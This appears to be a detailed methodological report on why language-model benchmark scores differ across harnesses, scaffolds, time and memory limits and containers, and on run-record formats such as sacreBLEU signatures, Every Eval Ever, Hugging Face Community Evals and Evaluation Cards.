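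Updates to evaluation software can change scores too, as has happened with lm-eval-harness and Unitxt. Changes outside the harness can also affect results. Batzner and colleagues reran a HELM recipe and got different questions because the row order had changed elsewhere in the data-processing software. If a developer corrects a model's chat template after release, a provider may keep using the old one. Epoch AI lists outdated templates among the reasons providers' scores differ.

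Tasks for agents often depend on software packages, websites and online services that change without warning. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark had gone through human review and testing before its release, but within months such changes had affected 12 tasks. Each task comes with a reference solution known to be correct. The auditors found the changes by rerunning these solutions, because a task is broken if its own solution no longer passes. They removed the outside dependency where they could and locked it to one version where they could not.

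Fixing, or "pinning", a version prevents some of these changes but not all of them.

| What can change | What an evaluator can pin | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software | The version of the harness and of every package it uses | Bugs in that version remain |
| Dataset | The revision, or a saved copy | Nothing, if the copy is complete |
| Open-weight model on the evaluator's machine | The model revision, chat template, engine version and number format | Rounding on other hardware or with other batches |
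| Hosted model | The most specific version name the provider offers | The provider's software, hardware and server load, and whether the model remains available |
| Agent task that uses outside software | Package versions and saved copies of web pages | Any live service that the task still needs |

### What a scaffold adds to the configuration

A scaffold runs a model in a loop. It gives the model instructions and a list of tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and the model replies with an action. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model for the next action. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time. Each of these parts belongs to the configuration and can differ between scaffolds.

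On SWE-bench Verified, agents fix 500 real problems in open-source software, and automated tests check the fixes. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, presumably in percentage points. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agent benchmark.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found a larger effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), although it wasn't the subject of their study. They ran three open-weight models with two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. Devstral-2, a model specialized for coding, solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent but only 34.9% with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained with R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% with nano-agent and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore led by 32 points with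 nano-agent but by only half a point with R2E-Gym. The experiment doesn't show why Devstral-2 did so badly with R2E-Gym, but the model may have been a poor match for that scaffold's tools or instructions.

They mainly studied how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran all 500 tasks ten times in each of 12 setups, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. A model that scores 2 points more than its predecessor in a single run may not be any better.

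Setting the temperature to zero did not make scores more repeatable. For Qwen3-32B with nano-agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. DeepSWE-preview's average with the same scaffold also fell, from 31.4% to 20.4%. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A small difference in an early command changes what the agent sees next, which can lead it to try a different solution.

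The average also hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, has a stricter counterpart, pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For a task that an agent solves in c of m runs:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a task that an agent solves in seven of ten runs, pass@5 is 100%, because any five runs must include at least one success. Pass^5, which requires all five runs to succeed, is C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 21/252, or 8.3%. Averaged over all tasks, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, while its average score was 34.4%. Because the same agent's score can vary this much, a report has to state both the measure and the number of attempts.

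Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each task five times and found that agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next under identical conditions. They argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than an equally accurate one whose failures are unpredictable.

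Scaffolds also affect what an evaluation costs. In Batzner and colleagues' comparison of results on CocoaBench, a benchmark for general digital agents, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster on average. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Code cost less than the benchmark's own CORE-Agent with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. It substantially raised the accuracy of one model and lowered that of the other, so no fixed correction would turn a CORE-Agent score into a Claude Code score, even for two models from the same family.

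### Time limits, memory and containers

Agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, its own software and a set share of the host computer's memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench also limits how long an agent may spend on each task. Buchanan and colleagues show that much of the apparent difference between scaffolds can come from this limit.

Suppose two scaffolds would each solve eight of ten tasks given enough time. The faster one needs 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 minutes for the eight tasks, and the slower one needs twice as long for each. With a 20-minute limit, the faster scaffold scores 80% and the slower one 40%. With a 40-minute limit, both score 80%.

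OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard one. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed. For GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Timeouts were a common cause of failure overall, ending 68% of failed attempts with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, though these scaffolds ran different models.

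A time limit also makes the score depend on the speed of the server and the computer. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents on 144 tasks and found that the model's own work took 40–45% of the time, while running tools and starting up took the rest. If a provider took twice as long to reply, a 10-minute task would take 14 minutes or more, and an agent with a 12-minute limit would fail it even if the provider returned the right tokens.

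The longest time limit is not always best, because people who use agents care about speed and may have little use for one that needs 32 times as long. But a score under a short limit measures speed and ability together, so readers need to know the limit to interpret it.

Memory limits can have a similar effect. In early 2026, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and scaffold at six levels of computing resources. ZenML explains that Anthropic's evaluation setup treated the resources listed for each task as both a guarantee and a hard limit. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), removing the limit raised the score by a statistically significant 6 points. Under the strictest setting, infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts.

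The drop in errors can explain only part of the gain. If every error had disappeared and the agent had then solved 60% of the affected tasks, the score would have risen by about 3.5 points. Chance could account for some of the rest, or the agent may have used methods that need more memory.

*AgentCgroup* helps explain why strict limits cause failures. A coding agent's software used a steady 185 MB or so, but individual tool calls could push memory use to as much as 15.4 times its average. Resource use also varied by a factor of 1.8 between runs of the same task. A limit based on one test run can therefore be too low for another run that takes an equally good approach.

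Buchanan and colleagues dealt with this by raising tight limits to about 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. This was one of several kinds of repair in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The auditors found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, some with more than one:

- In 16 tasks, the tests did not match the instructions. One task's tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions never mentioned.
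- In 12 tasks, outside software or services had changed.
- In 8 tasks, the resources or environment were inadequate.

The researchers ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points and positions by up to three places, but the two rankings remained very similar, with a correlation of 0.958. Most of the change came from five tasks whose old tests rejected valid solutions, rather than from computing resources.

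A container may not enforce the limits in its settings. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), each container had a recorded memory limit of 8 GiB, but measurements showed agents using more. The benchmark's prompt also states the agent's memory and processing power, so anyone who changes the allocation has to change the prompt too.

Sometimes containers don't work at all. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70.0%. On all 500, it could have scored anything from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the other 23. If a container has internet access, an agent may find the benchmark's answers online, so evaluators have to keep adding to a list of blocked sites.

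### Tools that standardize agent runs

Harbor is an open-source framework for running agents in containers. Its tasks combine the instructions, the environment, the resource limits, a reference solution and the tests that grade the result. Evaluators can run a specific version of a benchmark with a single command:

```
harbor run -d terminal-bench/terminal-bench@4.0.0
```

The announcement of Terminal-Bench 4.0 explains how to read the three parts of the version number:

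- A change in the first number means that evaluators have to run their agents again, because the tasks, tools or resources have changed.
- A change in the second means that they only need to grade the existing results again, because the tests have changed.
- A change in the third means that they can keep their old scores, because the update affects only things like documentation.

This is more informative than an ordinary version number, which doesn't show whether old scores are still valid. Version 4.0 got a new first number because it removed eight tasks and changed the resources. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Two of the eight tasks were removed because all the latest models solved them every time. Removing tasks like these lowers the scores of unchanged models, so scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable.

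The rule for the third number includes pinning a dependency that used to change, which may be too generous. If a change in the dependency had already broken the task, as in the 12 cases that Buchanan and colleagues found, some old scores would include failures that the agent did not cause.

The Harbor command identifies the tasks, but evaluators also have to report the model, the scaffold version and the system that runs the containers. Buchanan and colleagues note that systems such as Docker and Daytona enforce memory limits and isolate files in different ways. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists each score under a combination of model and agent because the agent can affect the score so much.

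Converting benchmarks to a shared format can also introduce errors. Buchanan and colleagues audited 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection that draws on 29 benchmarks. Their automated audit marked 14 tasks as suspect, and human reviewers confirmed that 12 were defective. The reviewers also found problems the audit had missed, including two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. One bug made the grader run the agent's program twice. Because the tasks share this code, correcting a bug once fixes it for all of them.

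The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from researchers at Princeton, covers several agent benchmarks and reports cost as well as accuracy. Batzner and colleagues took their CORE-Bench Hard comparison from its data. The leaderboard lists the same model with more than one scaffold, so readers can see how much a score depends on the scaffold. A companion dashboard covers the team's work on reliability, including how consistently agents perform when they repeat a task.

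## Recording evaluation runs in a common format

When a Terminal-Bench score is published with the benchmark version, model and scaffold, readers can see part of the configuration that produced it. Machine translation researchers have had a tool for reporting the configuration with the score since 2018, because evaluators were computing the field's main metric, BLEU, in different ways under the same name.

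### BLEU and its signature

BLEU compares a machine translation with a human one, the reference:

BLEU = BP × exp( ¼ × (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) )

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a word. Suppose the reference is "The storm has passed, thankfully." and the model writes "The storm has passed." A program that splits text only at spaces finds no match for "passed." because the reference has "passed," with a comma, so p₁ is 3/4. A program that treats punctuation marks as separate words finds all five of the translation's words, including the period, in the reference, so p₁ is 1.

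*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) lists three choices that make published BLEU scores incomparable: how the program splits words, handles capital letters, and smooths the score when some sequences have no match. It cites Matt Post, who found in 2018 that common setups could differ by up to 1.8 BLEU points.

Post's tool, sacreBLEU, does the splitting itself and prints a signature with each score:

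```
nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0
```

This signature means that version 2.0.0 of the program used one reference per sentence, kept capital letters, counted all four sequence lengths even in very short sentences, split the text with the 13a tokenizer, and applied exponential smoothing. If two papers give the same signature and use the same test set, their scores were calculated in the same way.

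A one-line signature is enough for BLEU because scoring a finished translation involves few choices and no randomness. The signature doesn't cover how the model produced the translation. Scores on language model benchmarks depend on many more settings, some of which are often unknown, so evaluators need a run record, a structured file that stores a score with the configuration that produced it.

### Datasets, benchmarks and runs

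A run record is one of three kinds of metadata that researchers have tried to standardize.

| What the metadata describes | Main standard | What it could contain for ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Croissant | The files, their checksums, the columns and the licence |
| Benchmark | BenchmarkCards | What the questions are meant to measure, where they came from, how to score them and their known limitations |
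| Run | Every Eval Ever | One model's score, who ran the test, and the software and settings they used |

Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files and columns in enough detail for software to load them. It can also give each file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. An evaluator who saved the checksums could detect the silent dataset edits that lm-eval-harness and Unitxt can miss.

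BenchmarkCards is a template for describing a benchmark independently of any model, and Auto-BenchmarkCards fills it in automatically. According to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), Auto-BenchmarkCards extracts information from Unitxt catalogues, Hugging Face pages and research papers, has a language model write the card, and then checks the card for factual consistency. The Unitxt catalogue is therefore useful even to people who don't run evaluations with it.

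LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with HELM and 48.8% with lm-eval-harness. Neither a dataset file nor a benchmark card could explain the difference, because both scores would link to the same file and the same card. Only a run record can show what a particular evaluator did, since a card can only describe how evaluators are supposed to score MMLU.

The EvalEval Coalition, a community of researchers who study AI evaluation, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. It has a schema, which defines the fields of a record, along with converters and a public datastore on Hugging Face. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the schema and about 110 commented less formally. Batzner and colleagues list three conditions for including a field:

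- At least one evaluation framework or published result already reported it.
- Most contributors thought it was necessary for interpreting or reusing a score.
- They expected that other people would be able to report it in future.

Information that failed any of these conditions went into a free-form field, `additional_details`, or was left out. The first condition keeps the schema practical, but it also means a setting nobody reports can't get its own field, however much it affects scores.

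### What a record contains

Each record is a JSON file about one run of one model, starting with the source of the result. `source_type` is `evaluation_run` if the contributor has the run itself, and `documentation` if they copied the score from a paper or leaderboard. `evaluator_relationship` shows whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test, which matters because developers have an interest in high scores. `eval_library` gives the name and version of the harness.

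The relationship field is harder to fill in than it looks. For example, the website LLM Stats gathers scores from many places, so it may be independent of a model's developer even when the score came from that developer. A fix for this was still awaiting approval in July 2026, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a list of comments on the schema.

`model_info` identifies the model and how the evaluator accessed it. For a model on an online service, `inference_platform` names the provider. For a model on the evaluator's own machine, `inference_engine` gives the name and version of the software, such as vLLM.

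`generation_config` holds settings such as temperature, the token limit and stop sequences. For agents it can also list the tools, the limits on the run and the type of container. If a setting is unknown, contributors are supposed to leave it out instead of entering the usual default, so a missing temperature doesn't mean a temperature of zero.

Each score comes with a `metric_config` that records whether higher or lower is better, the type of score and its range. A score of 0.31, for example, would be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on many coding tests. If a language model graded the replies, the `metric_config` can also include the judge's name and prompt. For perplexity, the lm-eval-harness converter keeps the names `word_perplexity` and `byte_perplexity`, so analysts are less likely to combine the two by accident.

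An optional companion file has one line for each question. Each line can include the prompt, the reference answer, the reply or full conversation, the extracted answer, the extraction method, the mark, the number of tokens and any error message. The main record stores the companion file's checksum and number of lines.

The companion file also has a `sample_hash`, computed from the prompt and the reference answer. When Batzner and colleagues reran the HELM recipe that selected different questions, none of the hashes matched between the two runs. All 1,000 question numbers did match, because HELM numbers questions by their position. Anyone who had paired the results by number would have compared answers to different questions.

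The hash is less helpful for comparing harnesses. It includes the prompt, so even an added "Question:" changes it, and the same MMLU question would get different hashes in HELM and lm-eval-harness. The lm-eval-harness converter also keeps that harness's own hash of the dataset row, which doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but the row hash can match questions only between runs that have one.

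### From harness logs to records

Few people would copy all this by hand, so Every Eval Ever comes with converters for three harnesses.

| Harness | What the converter reads | How it builds the record |
|---|---|---|
| lm-eval-harness | The results file and, on request, the logged samples | Makes one record for each task, with a separate result for each metric and filter |
| HELM | Four required files from the run's folder and an optional file of overall statistics | Combines the files; without the optional one, the record may contain no overall score |
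| Inspect AI | One log file | Copies the scores along with the solver's steps, tools, limits and any judge prompt |

For the model that got 72 of 100 science questions right, lm-eval-harness's results file would list `acc,none` as 0.72 and `acc_stderr,none` as about 0.045, where "none" means that no filter was applied. The converter turns these into one accuracy result with a standard error. It changes `higher_is_better: true` to `lower_is_better: false`, copies the harness version and date, and parses the model's name from the run's model arguments. It puts the number of few-shot examples in `additional_details`.

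The conversion can introduce errors. According to Batzner and colleagues, the converter records the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In the weather example, that option is rain, but `acc_norm` selects drought. The per-question file could therefore list "rain" as the answer next to a mark of 1 that was given for "drought".

The converter also records a score of 0 and marks the answer as incorrect if it finds no numerical score for a question, so an ungraded question looks the same as a wrong answer. The schema is meant to avoid such silent defaults for generation settings. Leaving the score empty would be safer if the schema allowed it.

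Contributors can check a record on their own computer before submitting it to the datastore as a pull request (a proposed change). An automated validator then checks that required fields are present, values have the right type, and any companion files exist. It rejects unknown top-level fields and warns about likely duplicates. A maintainer then decides whether to accept the record. The validator can't detect a plausible but wrong score, such as one copied from the wrong row of a table.

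### Two records for LLaMA-65B

Here are shortened records for LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores, as someone might enter them from Hugging Face's article. The model identifier and timestamps are invented, and arrows mark the fields that differ.

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "mmlu/meta/llama-65b/1780000000.0",   <--
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000000.0",                 <--
  "source_metadata": {
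    "source_type": "documentation",
    "source_organization_name": "Hugging Face",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {
    "name": "helm",                                      <--
    "version": "unknown"
  },
  "model_info": { "id": "meta/llama-65b" },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "mmlu",
    "metric_config": {
      "score_type": "continuous", "lower_is_better": false,
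      "max_score": 1, "min_score": 0
    },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.637 }                  <--
  }]
}
```

```
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "mmlu/meta/llama-65b/1780000060.0",   <--
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000060.0",                 <--
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "documentation",
    "source_organization_name": "Hugging Face",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
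  },
  "eval_library": {
    "name": "lm-eval-harness",                           <--
    "version": "unknown"
  },
  "model_info": { "id": "meta/llama-65b" },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "mmlu",
    "metric_config": {
      "score_type": "continuous", "lower_is_better": false,
      "max_score": 1, "min_score": 0
    },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.488 }                  <--
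  }]
}
```

The identifiers and timestamps would differ between any two records, so the harness name is the only clue to why the scores are 15 points apart. To use it, the reader has to know or find out that HELM had the model write the letter of its answer, while lm-eval-harness compared the log-likelihoods of the full answers.

The harness name can also be misleading. MMLU's original code gave LLaMA-65B 63.6%, almost the same score as HELM, although records of the two runs would list different software. After volunteers rewrote lm-eval-harness's MMLU task to match the original code, a record of a new run would list the same harness as a record of the old 48.8% score, even though the scoring method had changed. Only the harness version could distinguish those two records, and in this case it is unknown.

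The main record has no standard field for the scoring method. Both metrics are plain accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. HELM's record might include a token limit and a temperature, which would suggest that the model wrote its answers. But their absence from the other record wouldn't rule out written answers, because contributors often omit such settings. A companion file would be better evidence, since it could show a letter in one case and a full answer in the other, but scores copied from an article rarely come with one.

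A contributor could describe how the evaluator obtained the answer under `additional_details`, but other people's software probably wouldn't look for it there. A standard field would work better. It seems to meet the schema's conditions, because lm-eval-harness's `output_type` and HELM's adapter method already record much of this information. To cover the MMLU case, the field would also have to distinguish between scoring a letter and scoring the full text.

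### Few required fields, random names and permanent records

The schema requires a harness, a model, a source and at least one result, but not the prompt, the temperature or the number of few-shot examples. Batzner and colleagues chose this so that the datastore could include existing results, many of which lack these details. About 71% of the runs it held in May 2026 came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Requiring the full configuration would probably have excluded most of them.

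Even the requirement to name the harness is loosely enforced. The schema lists `eval_library` as required, but in a worked example in the paper, the validator accepts an MMLU record without it and issues a warning. The coalition's reviewers want the documentation to recommend entering "unknown" when the harness isn't known. That entry is honest and meets the requirement, but readers still wouldn't know which harness produced the score.

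The second choice concerns how to name a record. One option is a fingerprint, a code computed from the configuration:

fingerprint = hash(model, benchmark, harness, prompt, temperature, …)

A fingerprint computed from a run's settings would make duplicates easy to find, because two runs with the same configuration would share it. Every Eval Ever instead gives each record's file a random name, a UUID, partly because a fingerprint works only if the list of settings is complete. If nobody had recorded the harness for the two LLaMA scores, their fingerprints would be identical and the scores would look like conflicting reports of a single run. A fingerprint also couldn't distinguish repeated runs of one configuration, such as the 23 LiveMCPBench runs, whose scores varied widely.

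Random file names keep every run separate, but analysts then have to remove the duplicates. If three people copy the same score from one paper, the datastore can hold three records that look like independent confirmations. The `evaluation_id` inside the file doesn't prevent this because it includes the time the contributor created the record. As one reviewer pointed out, submitting the same result again would therefore produce a redundant copy.

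Random names also depend on software that generates them correctly, and an earlier bug gave the ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge results the same filename. Still, random names seem right for a collection with so many gaps. Analysts can compute fingerprints later from whatever fields are available, but they can't recover runs that a shared fingerprint has merged or overwritten.

The third choice is to keep accepted records permanently. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one gets a `superseded_by` note pointing to the new one. A retracted record stays in the datastore with a flag and a reason. If people disagree about a result, maintainers can mark it as disputed, but they don't decide which of two valid runs is correct.

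Keeping flagged results in the collection lets other researchers repeat an old analysis with the data it originally used. But anyone who downloads the whole collection and ignores the flags will include results known to be wrong. Batzner and colleagues call the procedure a proposal because no dispute over the data had yet tested it.

### The case for stricter requirements

The person running an evaluation usually has its settings and can save them with almost no effort. If the format makes them optional, later readers have to recover any that are missing, which may be impossible once a provider retires the model or someone deletes the logs.

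Some of the schema's reviewers want it to require more information. One proposed requiring contributors to state whether they used an online service or a local model, and to link to the weights if these are public. Others asked for stricter data types and a required field for how the data entered the collection.

But requiring a field doesn't guarantee useful contents. Reviewers noted that when an evaluation used no standard harness, contributors entered many different things as the harness name. If a temperature field were compulsory, contributors could likewise enter guesses, which are worse than blanks because readers may mistake them for the settings actually used.

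As a compromise, the validator could require the harness version, prompt, scoring method and generation settings for new runs, with "not applicable" as an allowed value, and remain lenient with old reports. The schema already distinguishes the two as `evaluation_run` and `documentation`. The converters would supply many of the required values automatically, so the extra work would fall mainly on people who write their own evaluation code.

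### Use in 2026 and Hugging Face's shorter format

The schema was still at version 0.2.2 when the coalition reviewed it in July 2026. The review had 79 open comments, including requests to reorganize the source fields and to distinguish an average over several tests from a score on one test, so later versions may differ substantially.

EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* reports that the datastore holds around 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. The coalition's Evaluation Cards project uses these records. Outside the coalition, a proposal on the development site of Drupal, a system for building websites, would use the schema for its AI evaluation results.

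Hugging Face introduced a simpler format, Community Evals, in the same month that Every Eval Ever launched. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system in which scores sit in small files alongside each model and appear automatically on the benchmark's leaderboard. Anyone can submit a score through a pull request. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the documentation, requires only the dataset, the task and the score. If MMLU were registered as a benchmark, the HELM result could look like this:

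```
- dataset:
    id: cais/mmlu
    task_id: mmlu
  value: 63.7
```

The entry for the lm-eval-harness score would be identical except for `value: 48.8`. Contributors can add the date, a link to the source, notes and the dataset revision, but the format has no separate fields for the harness or the temperature.

There is no field for the scale either. One example in the documentation gives a score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions, as 20.90, and another gives a GPQA score as 0.412. The first is presumably a percentage and the second a proportion, but neither is labelled in the files. Every Eval Ever avoids this ambiguity when contributors fill in the minimum and maximum scores.

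Hugging Face puts instructions for running a benchmark in a separate file, `eval.yaml`, stored with the dataset. In a later version of Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the file for HLE specifies the system message, the solver and the model that grades the answers, while the file for the mathematics exam AIME 2026 specifies a framework and a task but no prompt. A submitted score may come from a different setup than the one in the file.

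The coalition has written a converter that sends Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face with a link back to the full record. So far it supports MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K. Before submitting a score, it checks for existing scores for the same model, dataset and task, and reports a conflict if it finds a different number. Two correct scores that differ because of their prompts would therefore count as a conflict, whereas the Every Eval Ever datastore would keep both.

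The two systems also differ in who can remove a score from view. On Hugging Face, a model's author can close a pull request to take down a disputed community score, and a benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard. The files' edit history still records changes, but a reader who looks only at the leaderboard won't see the removed or hidden results.

Hugging Face applies stricter standards to some results. A score gets a "verified" badge only if the evaluation ran with Inspect AI on Hugging Face's computing service. Hugging Face's *harbor-hf*, a tool for running agent benchmarks, checks and archives the logs, grading output and checksums before a run can be published. Both can have stricter requirements than Every Eval Ever because they control the run from the start. However, the complete harbor-hf logs stay in private storage, so outside readers can't inspect an agent's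 full session.

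## What shared records reveal and what they leave out

A run record is supposed to help readers find out why two scores differ. Batzner and colleagues, who developed Every Eval Ever, tested this on Stanford's published HELM results.

### Rerunning three models on fourteen benchmarks

The researchers reran three open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the 42 local results with the official ones. They converted both sets of results to Every Eval Ever records, matched questions by their sample hashes, and checked whether the two runs had the same score on each question under the benchmark's main metrics. Two different replies count as agreement if both are right or both are wrong.

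The questions matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, a test built from pairs of product listings. Its recipe selected different questions when the row order changed. The records showed the mismatch but not its cause, which the researchers traced by running HELM with two sets of package versions. HELM selected the official questions with version 2.0.3 of pandas, a library for handling tables, and the local ones with version 2.3.3.

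Among the comparisons that did match, Pythia had the largest disagreement on a test of reasoning from simple facts and rules. The official records contained empty replies with scores of zero, while the local replies contained text and earned low scores above zero. According to HELM's lower-level files, Pythia had started each official reply with a line break, which was the stop sequence, so the software had cut off everything it wrote. An empty reply alone could also have meant that the server had failed or that the model had written nothing. The converted records didn't include the original provider either. The researchers worked out from HELM's files and code that it was probably Together AI, whereas they had used Hugging Face's Transformers library.

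On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and local scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. Here the records did suggest a cause, because they listed a temperature of 1.0, at which replies vary from run to run. If a model has a chance p of getting a question right in any one run, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 92% is less impressive than it looks. By the same expression, a model with a 4% chance of answering each question correctly would reach 0.04² + 0.96² = 92.3%, almost entirely because both runs would be wrong. If p varies between questions around the same mean, the average agreement is higher by twice the variance of p. A weak model's scores can therefore agree closely between runs even if it rarely gets the same question right twice.

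The WikiFact records were also misleading about how many replies were scored. The settings specified five replies per question, but HELM's official file kept only one, while the local file kept all five. One metric gives credit if any of the five replies is right, so the local runs had more chances to succeed. The settings recorded only the number of replies requested, so finding out what the score was based on required checking the stored replies.

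Some smaller disagreements, mostly in Pythia's results, remained unexplained. The model had given different answers to the same questions, but the evidence couldn't show whether the cause was the number format, the tokenizer, the model files or the serving software.

The rerun is good evidence that shared records help researchers locate a disagreement. The records were less useful for explaining it, since two of the three main explanations depended on rerunning HELM or inspecting its internal files. HELM is also a favourable case because it publishes every request and response. Researchers can't compare runs question by question if all they have is a percentage from a paper.

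Batzner and colleagues also used the stored marks to estimate how hard individual questions are. Their model gives the chance that a language model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The researchers fitted a statistical model separately to results from GPQA-Diamond, a word-guessing game called Wordle Arena, and JudgeBench, which tests language models as judges. They conclude that Wordle Arena's questions are generally harder and vary more in difficulty. But a different group of language models took each test, so part of the difference could come from those groups. The analysis does show that researchers can reuse stored results without paying to run the language models again.

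### How often the fields are filled in

The Every Eval Ever datastore is large, but many of its records contain little more than a model, a benchmark and a score. The table shows how often a field is filled in, with the 31 source formats weighted equally.

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or dataset of the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of questions behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
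| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum number of tokens | 23% |

The inference platform looks much less commonly reported if every row counts equally. It is missing from 80.6% of rows and marked "unknown" in another 18.4%, which adds up to 99%, although Batzner and colleagues give 98% in their text. Some of the blanks are legitimate, because a model that runs locally has no online platform to name.

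The two averages differ in the same way as micro and macro averages of benchmark scores. One weights every row equally, which gives the largest sources more influence, while the other weights every format equally. If alphaXiv, which supplies 71% of the rows, counts as one of the 31 formats, it has 71% of the weight in the first average and about 3% in the second.

AlphaXiv can't be the whole explanation, though. If all the other rows named a platform, 29% of all rows would name one, not 1%. Other large sources must usually omit the platform too, while some small ones include it.

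Mixing the two averages can mislead. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers named the platform 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time, which makes the platform seem to be omitted far more often than temperature. When each format gets equal weight, the platform is reported more often than temperature. Most of the rows also don't come from model providers.

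A blank field may mean that the evaluator didn't disclose the setting, or that whoever copied the score left it out. Reading the original papers is a better way to find out. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked twelve well-known benchmark papers and their code repositories. They scored how well each paper documented the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and averaged the scores for the fields that applied.

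The four papers on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66, and the eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or identified the exact container image. Several gave an image's name and tag, but a developer can later attach the same tag to different software.

Copying errors therefore can't account for all the gaps in the datastore. But the scores from this small audit are rough, because one person did all the scoring in a single pass and had only the abstract and the repository for two of the papers. Some of the scoring rules are also debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got a zero for its scaffold, although it tested models with a plain prompt and no scaffold.

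### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, another EvalEval Coalition project, makes such gaps visible. It combines Every Eval Ever's run records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. Reuel and colleagues based the design on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with technical and policy specialists.

Each score on the site has a path of up to five levels instead of just a benchmark name. The table shows the path for GPT-5's score of 99.4% "on MATH".

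| Level | What it identifies | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | An index or suite that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path helps readers avoid comparing a full benchmark with a subset, or a single test with an average of several. It has no level for the prompt or the harness, so LLaMA-65B's two conflicting MMLU scores could have the same path.

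The site adds four signals to help readers interpret the scores.

| Signal | How the site works it out |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Checks for the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. Agent runs also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. |
| Completeness | Averages how fully 28 fields describe the benchmark |
| Provenance | Shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score, whether others reported it too, and which risks are associated with the benchmark |
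| Comparability | Flags large differences between setups or between reporters |

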